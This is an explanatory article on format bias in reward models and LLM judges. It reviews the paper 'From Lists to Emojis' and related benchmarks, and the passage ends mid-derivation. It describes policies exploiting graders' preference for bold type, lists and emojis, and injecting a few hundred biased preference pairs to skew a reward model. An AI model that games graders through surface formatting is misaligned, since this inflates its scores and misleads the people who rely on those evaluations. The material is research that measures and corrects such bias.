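# Format bias in reward models and the paper "From Lists to Emojis"

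## Reward models, preference training and what counts as format bias

Format bias is the tendency of a system that grades text to score an answer higher for its layout or surface style, such as bold type, a numbered list or an emoji, when the content is the same. It matters because developers use automatic graders to train and rank language models. One example comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which the language model GPT-4 compares two answers to the same instruction. The instruction was to name five countries that start with S. One model wrote a short opening sentence and a numbered list of Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Syria and Serbia. Another wrote "Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Singapore, Senegal" on a single line. Both answers are correct, but GPT-4 preferred the numbered list.

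*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and six others like it. The six authors, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Maryland, wanted to know whether scores on popular instruction-following benchmarks, which test models on open-ended requests, reflect what the models can do. They also studied how a chatbot can pick up a grader's bias during training.

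### From preference pairs to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and in this setting researchers call it a policy. The policy first learns to predict text, then learns to imitate sample answers in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The next stage is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which requires a way to tell better answers from worse ones.

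The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt x with two answers, a⁺, which a person or another model marked as better, and a⁻, which lost. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r(x, a), as a stand-in for human approval. The usual link between these numbers and the choices in the data is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the probability that answer a₁ beats answer a₂ is

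P(a₁ beats a₂) = exp(r(x, a₁)) / [exp(r(x, a₁)) + exp(r(x, a₂))] = σ(r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Only the gap between the two rewards counts. If it is zero, each answer wins half the time. If it is 0.5, the higher-scoring answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + 0.607), or about 62%. Now suppose that a numbered list adds 0.5 to an answer's reward whatever the answer contains, and that a competing plain answer has better content worth 0.3. The list still comes out 0.2 ahead, and the model predicts that the worse answer will win about 55% of the time.

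Training adjusts the reward model's parameters θ to make the observed choices as probable as possible. It maximises the log-likelihood

ℓ(θ) = Σ log σ(rθ(x, a⁺) − rθ(x, a⁻)),

summed over all pairs; with a minus sign in front, this is the loss. A pair with equal rewards contributes 0.69 to the loss, and widening the gap to 0.5 in favour of the winner cuts that to 0.47. The formula contains no term for the reason behind a choice. If winning answers contain lists more often than losing ones, a higher score for lists lowers the loss, even where the labellers chose those answers for their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also point to a sampling problem: a small group of labellers stands in for the much larger public that will use the model.

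The last step is to train the policy π towards answers with high rewards without letting it drift too far from the model it started as, π₀. The standard objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − η · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average E runs over prompts and over answers drawn from π. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one, and η sets the price of moving.

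This penalty offers little protection against format bias. Suppose the starting model writes a list half the time and each list adds 0.5 to the reward. A policy that always writes a list, and is otherwise the same, has moved from the starting model by log 2, or 0.69. With η at 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues set for one of their training methods, the penalty for this move is 0.07, while the average reward rises by 0.25. If the starting model produces a very good answer once in a thousand attempts, producing it every time means a move of log 1000, or 6.9, and a penalty ten times as large. This is one possible explanation for the remark in "From Lists to Emojis" that policies can exploit format more easily than they can improve content.

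### Four ways of using the reward

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy's parameters. A larger n creates more chances for an answer to be selected because of its formatting.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs with a supervised loss and skips the reinforcement learning. For each pair the loss is

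−log σ(η log[π(a⁺|x) / π₀(a⁺|x)] − η log[π(a⁻|x) / π₀(a⁻|x)]).

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, except that the reward is now the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving an answer and the starting model's. DPO can run on human labels alone, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments a reward model supplied the labels. The starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest rewards formed the pair.

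Iterative DPO repeats this in rounds. After each round, the updated policy generates new answers, the reward model ranks them, and training continues on the new pairs. If the policy has started to use more lists, more of the answers ranked in the next round will therefore contain them.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic RLHF algorithm, uses the reward model throughout training. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. PPO then updates the policy in small steps, subject to the KL penalty, to make answers that scored higher than expected more likely.

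### What the leaderboards measure

AlpacaEval gives 805 fixed instructions to the model under test and to a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. The order of the two answers is random because judges can favour a position. In the countries example, the baseline wrote the numbered list, so the judge may also have chosen it because it came from the judge's own model family. The leaderboard is now mainly of historical interest, as it was last updated in December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*

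In Chatbot Arena, renamed Arena in January 2026, a user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for one of the answers. The operators then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, estimating one strength coefficient per chatbot rather than one reward per answer. AlpacaEval's developers treat the Arena ranking as the standard their cheaper test should reproduce. If formatting influences voters, agreement with the Arena cannot show that a benchmark is free of format bias.

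### The seven format patterns

Zhang and colleagues study seven surface features: length, bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". They illustrate each feature with a pair of answers, though some pairs isolate the feature much better than others.

| Pattern | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A news category, then the headline repeated | The category alone | None of substance |
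| Bold | "Arts & Culture" in bold | The same words in plain type | None |
| List | Five countries in a numbered list | Five countries on one line | An opening sentence; two of the countries |
| Emoji | A Twitter bio with emojis | A bio without them | Wording; the rejected bio omits the person's name |
| Exclamation mark | An offer to help ending in "!", then a request for details | A similar offer and request, without "!" | Slight changes of wording |
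| Link | Two quotations with linked sources | A refusal to quote, with an offer to summarise | One answer attempts the task, the other declines |
| Affirmative opening | "Sure, here are five countries" and a list | "Here are 5 countries" and a list | Two of the countries |

The link example is weak evidence of a preference for links, since a judge could reasonably prefer an attempt to a refusal. Even the countries example mixes three patterns, because the winning answer is longer, begins with "Sure" and contains a list. Examples like these suggest which patterns to test, but measuring a preference for a pattern requires matched pairs of answers that differ only in that pattern.

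Format bias is a change in score that a format pattern causes when the content stays the same. For a reward model, it is the gap r(x, a with the pattern) − r(x, a without it). For any grader that picks winners, the measure is the pattern win rate, which is the share of matched pairs in which the formatted version wins, with ties counting half. A grader indifferent to the pattern has a win rate of 50%. Zhang and colleagues use "preference model" for anything that ranks answers this way, whether people, a reward model or a general language model prompted to act as judge.

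A win rate above 50% can be justified. Numbered steps can make a recipe easier to follow, and a link can carry information that plain text lacks, so format and content are not always separable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these preferences may be intrinsic to people. They argue that training can amplify even a real human preference, because the policy keeps producing whatever the reward model scores highly. The harm is clearest when a pattern earns the same bonus whether or not it helps the reader, or when the bonus outweighs a real difference in quality.

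Other researchers use the term "format bias" for problems that don't involve a grader rewarding decorative formatting. In *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, Long et al. (2025) use it to mean that a model's performance varies with the output format a user requires, such as a list or an answer inside particular markers. They tested 15 formats on eight tasks. With prompting and fine-tuning, they cut the variance of ChatGPT's performance across one family of formats from 235.33 to 0.71 squared percentage points. *Format as a Prior* applies the term to input, where models favour information presented in some data formats over others.

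### Length bias came first

Researchers had noticed by 2020 that RLHF made answers longer, but mostly attributed this to a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go* (October 2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues examined how much of the improvement from RLHF was really an increase in length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers, PPO raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then sorted answers into bins of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, so the effect of length depended heavily on the task.

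Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a formula that considered only length and gave the highest reward to answers near a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. On the dialogue data, it did so in 64%, against 63% for PPO. They caution that the simulated annotators who made these comparisons may themselves favour length. Even so, the learned reward models added little over the length formula in these comparisons. Singhal and colleagues traced the length bias mainly to the reward models, though they note that a longer answer can also be more informative.

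People also tend to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval's documentation compares automatic judges with human annotators on about 650 instructions. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the human majority 62.2% of the time, while an individual annotator matched the majority of the others 65.7%.

Model builders could take advantage of this. Dubois and colleagues found that telling the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its AlpacaEval win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. The losing line of countries came from an older GPT-4 under the concise instruction, which lowered that model's overall win rate from 15.8% to 9.4%. To correct for length, they fitted a logistic regression that explains each verdict by the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers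 were equally long. With this length-controlled win rate, the baseline's range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The regression has no term for lists, which Dubois and colleagues name as another cue that automatic judges rely on.

Chatbot Arena made a broader adjustment in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a regression on human votes with added terms for length and for the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. With these terms included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length had by far the largest effect. LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational and cannot separate length from quality. A step-by-step explanation, for example, may make an answer both longer and better. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method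 to emojis and emotional tone.

### The preprint and the published paper

*From Lists to Emojis* first appeared in September 2024, a few weeks after the Arena's adjustment. According to the contribution statement in Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), the idea came from Lichang Chen, who had noticed that bold type and length could be used to game public benchmarks. The preprint measures bias in five preference models. It also adds to the training data a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer always wins, and tracks the effect through best-of-n sampling and both forms of DPO. The version published at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in Vienna in July 2025 covers seven preference models. It adds PPO, two worked cases in which formatting reverses GPT-4's ranking of two answers, and a debiasing method that splits the reward into a part for quality and a part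 for format.

Some material appears only in the preprint, including a table of how often high-ranking AlpacaEval models use each pattern, which bears directly on the paper's opening question. Llama-3-8B-it used bold type in 53.6% of its answers, and a Gemma model tuned on preference data used it in 96.4%. These figures show that successful models format heavily, but not how much of their success is due to the formatting.

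The preprint and the published version also differ on how the dataset for the injection experiment was built. The preprint describes sampling answers at random and deleting every pair in which either answer contains a pattern. The main text of the published version describes keeping pairs whose quality scores differ by more than 1.0, although a table caption there still describes deleting samples with the patterns. The chosen learning rate also changes, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁶. Yet both versions report 71,600 pairs and identical win rates for the experiment. The authors probably revised the description without rerunning the experiment, so anyone trying to reproduce it can't be sure which procedure to follow.

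## How strongly people, judges and reward models favour formatted answers

To measure format bias, Zhang and colleagues counted how often each pattern occurs in the winning and losing answers of four preference datasets. These counts include human votes, but they don't separate the effect of formatting from everything else that helps an answer win. The researchers also gave seven graders, none of them human, pairs of answers that differed in only one pattern, which isolates the effect of formatting.

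### Formatting in winning and losing answers

LMSYS-Arena contains 49,865 human votes from Chatbot Arena. The AlpacaEval set contains 169,927 GPT-4 verdicts on answers from 258 models. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average won. RLHFlow-Preference merges 700,000 pairs from several public collections, which used different kinds of labeller. For each pattern, the table gives the percentage of winning answers that contain it, then the percentage of losing answers that do.

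| Dataset (labeller) | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena (people) | 7.61 / 4.54 | 38.84 / 31.67 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 18.52 / 15.77 | 1.20 / 1.08 | 7.30 / 6.45 |
| AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | 42.76 / 16.78 | 61.73 / 49.96 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 23.34 / 21.84 | 1.58 / 1.32 | 10.08 / 9.11 |
| UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | 3.15 / 2.62 | 34.52 / 27.88 | 1.08 / 1.00 | 22.50 / 23.96 | 3.17 / 2.32 | 10.94 / 11.73 |
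| RLHFlow-Preference (mixed) | 2.40 / 1.74 | 14.99 / 10.77 | 0.49 / 0.61 | 15.41 / 15.93 | 2.15 / 1.89 | 5.58 / 5.19 |

Winning answers were also longer in all four datasets, by 13% in UltraFeedback and 36% in AlpacaEval.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour length, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings, and that GPT-4 typically favours them more strongly. In AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 labelled, bold type is 2.5 times as common in winning answers as in losing ones, compared with 1.7 times in the human votes. But the ratio for lists is about 1.2 in both datasets, and the ratio for exclamation marks is higher in the human votes. In UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled, exclamation marks and affirmative openings are more common in the losing answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that format influenced GPT-4 less there because it scored separate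 qualities. That is plausible, but the two GPT-4 datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers.

The paper also states that people do not share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links, but in its published table both are slightly more common in the answers people chose. For emojis, the difference is about 55 answers out of nearly 50,000. In the 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues gave the share of human-preferred answers with emojis as 0.073% instead of 0.73%, which made people look strongly averse to emojis. The claim about emojis may be left over from that misplaced decimal point.

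None of these gaps shows that formatting caused a win, since a stronger model may both format more and answer better. Formatting habits vary widely between models, so a vote for an answer with bold text is often also a vote for a particular model. The preprint reports bold type in 0.37% of the answers from a Llama model that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, compared with the 96.4% already mentioned for a preference-tuned Gemma. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each model's distinctive habits in markdown, the plain-text notation for bold, headers and lists. ChatGPT tends to put the key point of each list item in bold, while many of Claude's answers contain no bold at all.

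A further problem with AlpacaEval is that every comparison includes an answer from the same baseline model. When a weak model loses, the baseline's answer counts as the winner, so the same 805 baseline answers can be counted repeatedly. Much of the difference in bold type between winning and losing answers could reflect how that one model writes.

### Human votes after adjusting for model strength

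Regressions on arena votes deal with part of this problem. The LMSYS regression estimates the effect of style while controlling for the fact that some models win more often. Each style term is the relative difference between the two answers' values, (a − b) / (a + b), rescaled to a common spread, so an answer of 520 tokens counts as barely longer than one of 500, while 40 tokens count as much longer than 20. In April 2025 LMArena added the number of emojis and a tone label that a Gemini model assigned to each conversation.

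| Feature | 2024, markdown only | 2024, with length | 2025, with length, emojis and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | – | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | – | 0.029 |
| Neutral tone | – | – | −0.026 |

Between two equally strong models, a length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time. The coefficient for bold type is 0.019, so an answer with one standard deviation more bold type wins 50.5% of the time. Most of the apparent effect of lists disappears once the regression controls for length. The emoji coefficient is close to zero, which supports Zhang and colleagues' claim about emojis better than their own table does. Users did respond to tone, with very positive answers beating neutral ones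 64% of the time before any adjustment for which models wrote them.

A more recent analysis finds a clearer role for bold type. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and measured only the text visible to users when they voted. In a regression with all the formatting features, one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.6% for lists and 3.5% for emojis. After adding length and several measures of language, the figure for bold fell to 11.0% and the effect of lists was no longer statistically significant. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% win rate to about 53%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Arena coefficients because they use raw differences between answers instead of relative ones.

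The arena studies suggest that people modestly prefer formatted answers. But the studies can't separate the effect of formatting from that of quality, since a model may use bold type in the answers that contain more information. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted ranking with external benchmarks and found no evidence that it measured capability better than the raw ranking.

### Matched pairs with one pattern removed

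For the controlled test, Zhang and colleagues generated answers to Chatbot Arena prompts with seven open models. For each pattern except length, they kept answers that contained it and made a copy of each without it, giving 200 pairs per pattern. The graders were GPT-4 Turbo as a judge and six open models of different designs. Of these six, ArmoRM combines scores for several separate qualities, FsfairX is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, and OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX further trained to remove other biases. The table shows pattern win rates in per cent.

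| Grader | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
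| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 or 82 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

With 200 pairs and no ties, the standard error near 50% is about 3.5 points, so a score between about 43% and 57% is consistent with no preference. Most of the scores are far outside that range. ArmoRM has almost the strongest preference for bold type in the table and none for lists, so a single score for format bias would be misleading. OffsetBias has a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists (84% against 68.5%), a difference too large to be explained by chance.

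Zhang and colleagues tend to count only scores above 50% as bias, but a grader that penalises emojis whatever the content is also reacting to format. FsfairX rejected the version with emojis in 85% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues write that Zephyr is biased only towards exclamation marks and links, yet it chose the version without an affirmative opening in 79% of pairs. The paper also describes the pairwise model as biased on every pattern, but the model rated 70.5% of the pairs testing affirmative openings as ties.

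Some of the numbers conflict. Zephyr's list score is 50% in the main table but 82% in the detailed results. The text agrees with 50%, but 82% would fit better with Zephyr's training data, UltraFeedback, in which lists are clearly more common among the preferred responses. For GPT-4 Turbo, the detailed wins and ties on lists work out at 71%, not 75.75%. Neither conflict changes the overall result, but whether Zephyr favours lists remains unknown.

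The win rates also don't measure the size of a preference. GPT-4 Turbo could call a tie, and did in 53% of the list pairs. FsfairX gives every answer a decimal score, so even a tiny difference counts as a full win. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which FsfairX prefers a long answer with bold text to a short, correct one, by −3.0312 to −3.0468, although the long answer attributes the changing colour of leaves to a made-up "autumn hormone". Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap gives the long answer a 50.4% chance of winning.

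The answers in a matched pair may differ in more than format. The paper does not explain how the authors removed each pattern. Deleting the asterisks around a bold phrase doesn't change the words, but removing a link takes away information, and turning a list into prose can require rewriting.

### Is formatting part of the quality of an answer?

Zhang and colleagues treat a grader as unbiased if it picks the formatted version 50% of the time. But formatting can help readers, as numbered steps do in a recipe, so a better standard might be how often people pick the formatted version when they see the same pair.

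In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison for lists and four other features. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were the model's rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which answer was preferred. The automated graders were four reward models and three language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

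The graders preferred the list in 89.5% of cases. Comparing this with a 50% standard would overstate their bias, because people seem to prefer lists too. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, the lowest rate for any feature, compared with more than half for vague answers and for jargon. If the 89.5% applies to the reward models too, people must have chosen the list in at least about three-quarters of the pairs. This is the most direct evidence that much of the preference for lists is a human one, although the test used short, single-sentence questions, and people might feel differently about lists in a long argument or a personal conversation. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test bold type or emojis separately.

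Zhang and colleagues reply that even a genuine human preference for formatting causes problems once a policy trains on it. Suppose people prefer the list version of an answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, weighted by η, multiplies the odds of writing a list by exp(0.41/η). If η is 0.1, that factor is about 58, so a model that started with lists in half its answers would end up with lists in 98% of them. People who prefer prose, and prompts that suit it, would get lists too, unless the reward model had learned when prose is better.

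The dispute is therefore about whether a grader's preference depends on the context. A high average win rate for lists does no harm if the grader prefers lists for recipes and prose for condolences, but giving lists the same bonus on every prompt is a problem even when the average matches human taste. The matched-pair results in *From Lists to Emojis* can't distinguish the two cases, because the paper reports one average per pattern across all prompts.

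In spring 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned to please voters, in Chatbot Arena, where it reached second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the official version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that users had seen in the Arena. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena calling the experimental version "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The experimental version fell in the ranking after LMArena adjusted for style and sentiment. The emoji coefficient in that adjustment was slightly negative and the one for very positive tone was not, so the model's enthusiastic tone probably helped it more than its emojis did.

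### When formatting changes the verdict

A preference for formatting matters more when it reverses a judgement about content. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 ranked answer B above answer A, but ranked a formatted copy of A above B. In one, the question is how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon, and both answers give 148.51 metres. They consider B slightly more rigorous because it labels its variables and uses formal notation, but A is just as useful to a reader who only wants the length of the shadow.

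The other question asks what the last word at the end of the world will be, and who will say it. Answer A imagines four scenarios, while B discusses religious and literary sources. Adding bold type and a numbered list to A moved it from last place to first. The authors find B deeper, though this is partly a matter of taste for such a whimsical question. Both examples show that formatting can change GPT-4's ranking, but neither shows a wrong answer beating a right one. The paper gives no figure for how often such reversals happen. It cites Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, which had already found that evaluators sometimes rate answers with factual errors above answers that are too short or contain grammatical mistakes.

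*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures what share of a judge's correct verdicts become wrong when the formatting of the answers changes. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better. To test what the paper calls beauty bias, the team had a Gemini model remove attractive formatting from the better answer and add some to the worse one. A stronger Gemini model then checked the results, and the team kept the 304 pairs on which its choice still matched the human label.

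Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 22.1% of its correct verdicts, DeepSeek-R1 17.6%, o4-mini 13.7% and Kimi K2 12.2%. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed 41.1%. Rates for seven reward models ranged from 20.4% to 50.2%. More capable judges were thus less susceptible to formatting, but not immune. For Claude, formatting had the largest effect of the 12 biases in the benchmark, twice that of length. These judges all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current models may well have different rates.

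The checking step probably lowers the rates, because it discards pairs in which formatting also swayed the Gemini model. But some reversals are ordinary inconsistency. Across all 12 biases, 384 of Claude's verdicts changed from right to wrong, but 291 changed from wrong to right, against the direction of the injected bias.

### Why RewardBench missed the bias

Two of the reward models in JudgeBiasBench were both 82.2% accurate on the original versions of the formatting pairs. After the formatting changed, one reversed 20.4% of its correct verdicts and the other reversed 35.2%. Ordinary accuracy tests can therefore miss format bias, as happened with RewardBench, a widely used test of how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers first.

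*BiasScope* (2026) lists 2,985 pairs of answers in RewardBench: 358 on chat, 456 on difficult chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. A preference for bold type can lower a model's score only on pairs where the worse answer contains bold and the better one does not. According to Zhang and colleagues, such pairs make up at most 0.13% of any category. Some of their percentages correspond to less than one pair, so they can't be simple shares of each category, but the numbers are clearly tiny. For lists, the largest share is 8.36%, in the safety category, where the better answer is often a plain refusal. In ordinary chat, the better answer has the list far more often than the worse one does, so a bias towards lists would slightly raise a model's score.

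Shinoda and colleagues at NTT tested three reward models on most of RewardBench. On the pairs where the worse answer had more bold text, each model scored either 66.67% or 100%, which is consistent with there being only three such pairs. A model could have an extreme preference for bold text and still top this benchmark.

RM-Bench deliberately varies the style of its answers. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy split and the plainer style in the hard split, with the normal split in between. A reward model that judged only content would score about the same on all three. Shinoda and colleagues tested INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the reward model that led RewardBench in December 2025. It scored 96.60% on their RewardBench test set, but on RM-Bench it scored 92.76% on the easy split, 79.69% on the normal split and 52.40% on the hard split, where guessing would give 50%. FsfairX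 fell from 88.43% on the easy split to 49.82% on the hard one.

Much of this drop comes from length. When Shinoda and colleagues applied an existing correction for length alone to FsfairX, its score rose to 80.07% on the hard split and fell to 59.64% on the easy split. RM-Bench therefore detects a reliance on style that RewardBench misses, but its scores don't show how much of that reliance is on formatting such as bold type and lists.

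## How the bias passes from preference data into a trained model

A reward model can score well on RewardBench and still pass a format bias to policies trained with it. Zhang and colleagues studied this only for bold type and lists. They first added biased preference pairs to the training data of reward models and measured the resulting bias. They then used the biased models to select answers and to train policies.

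### Adding biased pairs to the data

The researchers started with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and added pairs built in the same way as their matched test pairs. In each added pair, the preferred answer contained bold type or a list, and the rejected answer was a copy without that formatting. They trained Llama-3-8B-it, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, as a reward model for one pass over the combined data, then measured its pattern win rates.

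| Injected pairs, as a share of the base data | Approximate number | Bold win rate after adding bold pairs (%) | List win rate after adding list pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not reported | 79.5 |

A hundred list pairs produced most of the effect on lists. The bold win rate hardly changed with 100 bold pairs, then jumped between 250 and 500. The paper gives a single figure for each number of pairs, so some of that jump may be variation between training runs. A reward model trained on about 500 bold pairs and 1,000 list pairs reached win rates of 83.0% for bold and 80.0% for lists. The researchers used more list pairs because the preference for bold tended to dominate when the numbers were equal.

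A simplified reward model helps explain why so few pairs are enough. Suppose the reward is a score for content plus a bonus w for bold type. In an injected pair the content scores cancel, so the reward gap is w and the loss is −log σ(w). The slope of this loss is −(1 − σ(w)), or −0.5 when w is zero, so every injected pair increases w. Pairs with no bold in either answer don't affect w, so if the base data contain no bold, nothing counteracts the 500 injected pairs. The loss keeps falling as w grows, so w stops increasing only because training ends. A real reward model has no separate parameter for bold, and what it learns from other pairs can affect how it scores bold. That may be why the model without injected pairs already chose bold 57.5% of the time.

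This explanation depends on clean base data. If bold were as common as in the full UltraFeedback dataset, 71,600 pairs would include about 2,260 winning answers and 1,880 losing answers with bold. Adding 500 winning answers with bold would raise the winners' share of bold answers only from 55% to 59%. Lists are far more common, so the winners' share of answers with lists would barely change.

The preprint and the published version give different accounts of whether the researchers removed formatted answers from the base data, but another experiment in the published paper suggests that they did. In that experiment, they used the same training setup but kept the formatted answers and injected no pairs. The reward model chose the bold answer in 89.0% of matched pairs and the list answer in 92.5%, both higher than any figure in the injection experiment. The injection experiment shows how easily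 a small contamination can bias a clean dataset, but ordinary UltraFeedback data produced an even stronger bias.

### Selecting one answer from many

For best-of-n sampling, the researchers had Llama-3-8B-it write up to 256 answers to each prompt, using the 805 AlpacaEval prompts and about 2,000 from UltraFeedback. With the reward model trained on both kinds of injected pair, the share of selected answers containing bold rose from 42.8% at n = 1 to 51.9% at n = 256, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

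These increases are modest for a reward model that picks the bold version of a matched pair 83% of the time. If the reward depended only on bold, the best of 256 answers would contain bold on nearly every prompt where the policy uses it even occasionally. The bonus for bold must therefore be small compared with the other differences between answers, which is consistent with a high win rate on matched pairs.

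The preprint also includes a comparison with the reward model trained without injected pairs. Zhang and colleagues report these shares for the best of 256 answers:

| Reward model | Bold, AlpacaEval (%) | Bold, UltraFeedback (%) | List, AlpacaEval (%) | List, UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 53.63 | 38.74 | 67.50 | 53.31 |
| No injected pairs | 60.50 | 42.30 | 69.94 | 55.53 |
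| 500 bold pairs | 65.84 | 45.51 | 72.80 | 57.23 |
| 1,000 list pairs | 59.38 | 42.92 | 71.68 | 60.07 |
| Both | 59.13 | 49.48 | 72.67 | 61.93 |

On AlpacaEval, the reward model without injected pairs increased bold slightly more than the one with both kinds, but the difference could be due to chance. On UltraFeedback, the injected pairs made a clear difference. Across both sets, weighted by number of prompts, selection with the model without injected pairs produces about half of the total increase in bold and three-tenths of the increase in lists. The injected pairs can explain only the rest.

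### Training a policy on the biased rewards

Training can change a policy much more than selection can. Zhang and colleagues first applied offline DPO to Llama-3-8B-it, using four reward models to rank five answers to each of 59,000 prompts. All four policies used more bold text and lists than the starting model, including the one whose reward model was trained without injected pairs.

To make the changes easier to see, "From Lists to Emojis" then switched to a starting model that had only had supervised fine-tuning and rarely used bold. This model was trained with the doubly injected reward model on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Offline DPO used all the prompts at once, while iterative DPO used them in three rounds of 20,000. The table gives, in percentages, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate, the share of AlpacaEval answers with each pattern, and scores on a programming test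 (HumanEval) and two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH). The last two rows show models that other groups trained from the same starting model without injected pairs.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Bold | List | HumanEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 0.37 | 26.96 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 30.0 |
| Offline DPO | 21.42 | 4.2 | 44.8 | 63.4 | 79.4 | 31.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 33.06 | 26.9 | 55.6 | 62.8 | 80.5 | 30.7 |
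| PPO | 28.76 | 22.7 | 46.9 | 64.0 | 73.6 | 30.6 |
| RLHFlow, iterative DPO | 31.3 | 41.5 | 48.74 | 64.0 | 82.1 | 30.9 |
| OpenRLHF, PPO | 33.39 | 7.85 | 57.44 | 67.7 | 74.1 | 30.6 |

Iterative DPO more than tripled the AlpacaEval win rate, while the MATH score barely changed and the HumanEval score fell by the equivalent of one problem. The policy may still have improved in more than formatting, because AlpacaEval tests open-ended requests, and a model can get better at those without getting better at mathematics. The OpenRLHF model has the highest AlpacaEval score in the table with bold in only 7.85% of its answers, so a high score doesn't require heavy use of bold. However, it uses lists more than any other model in the table.

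### How a small bonus becomes a large change

The objective from the first section, average reward minus η times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. Setting its derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to one, gives

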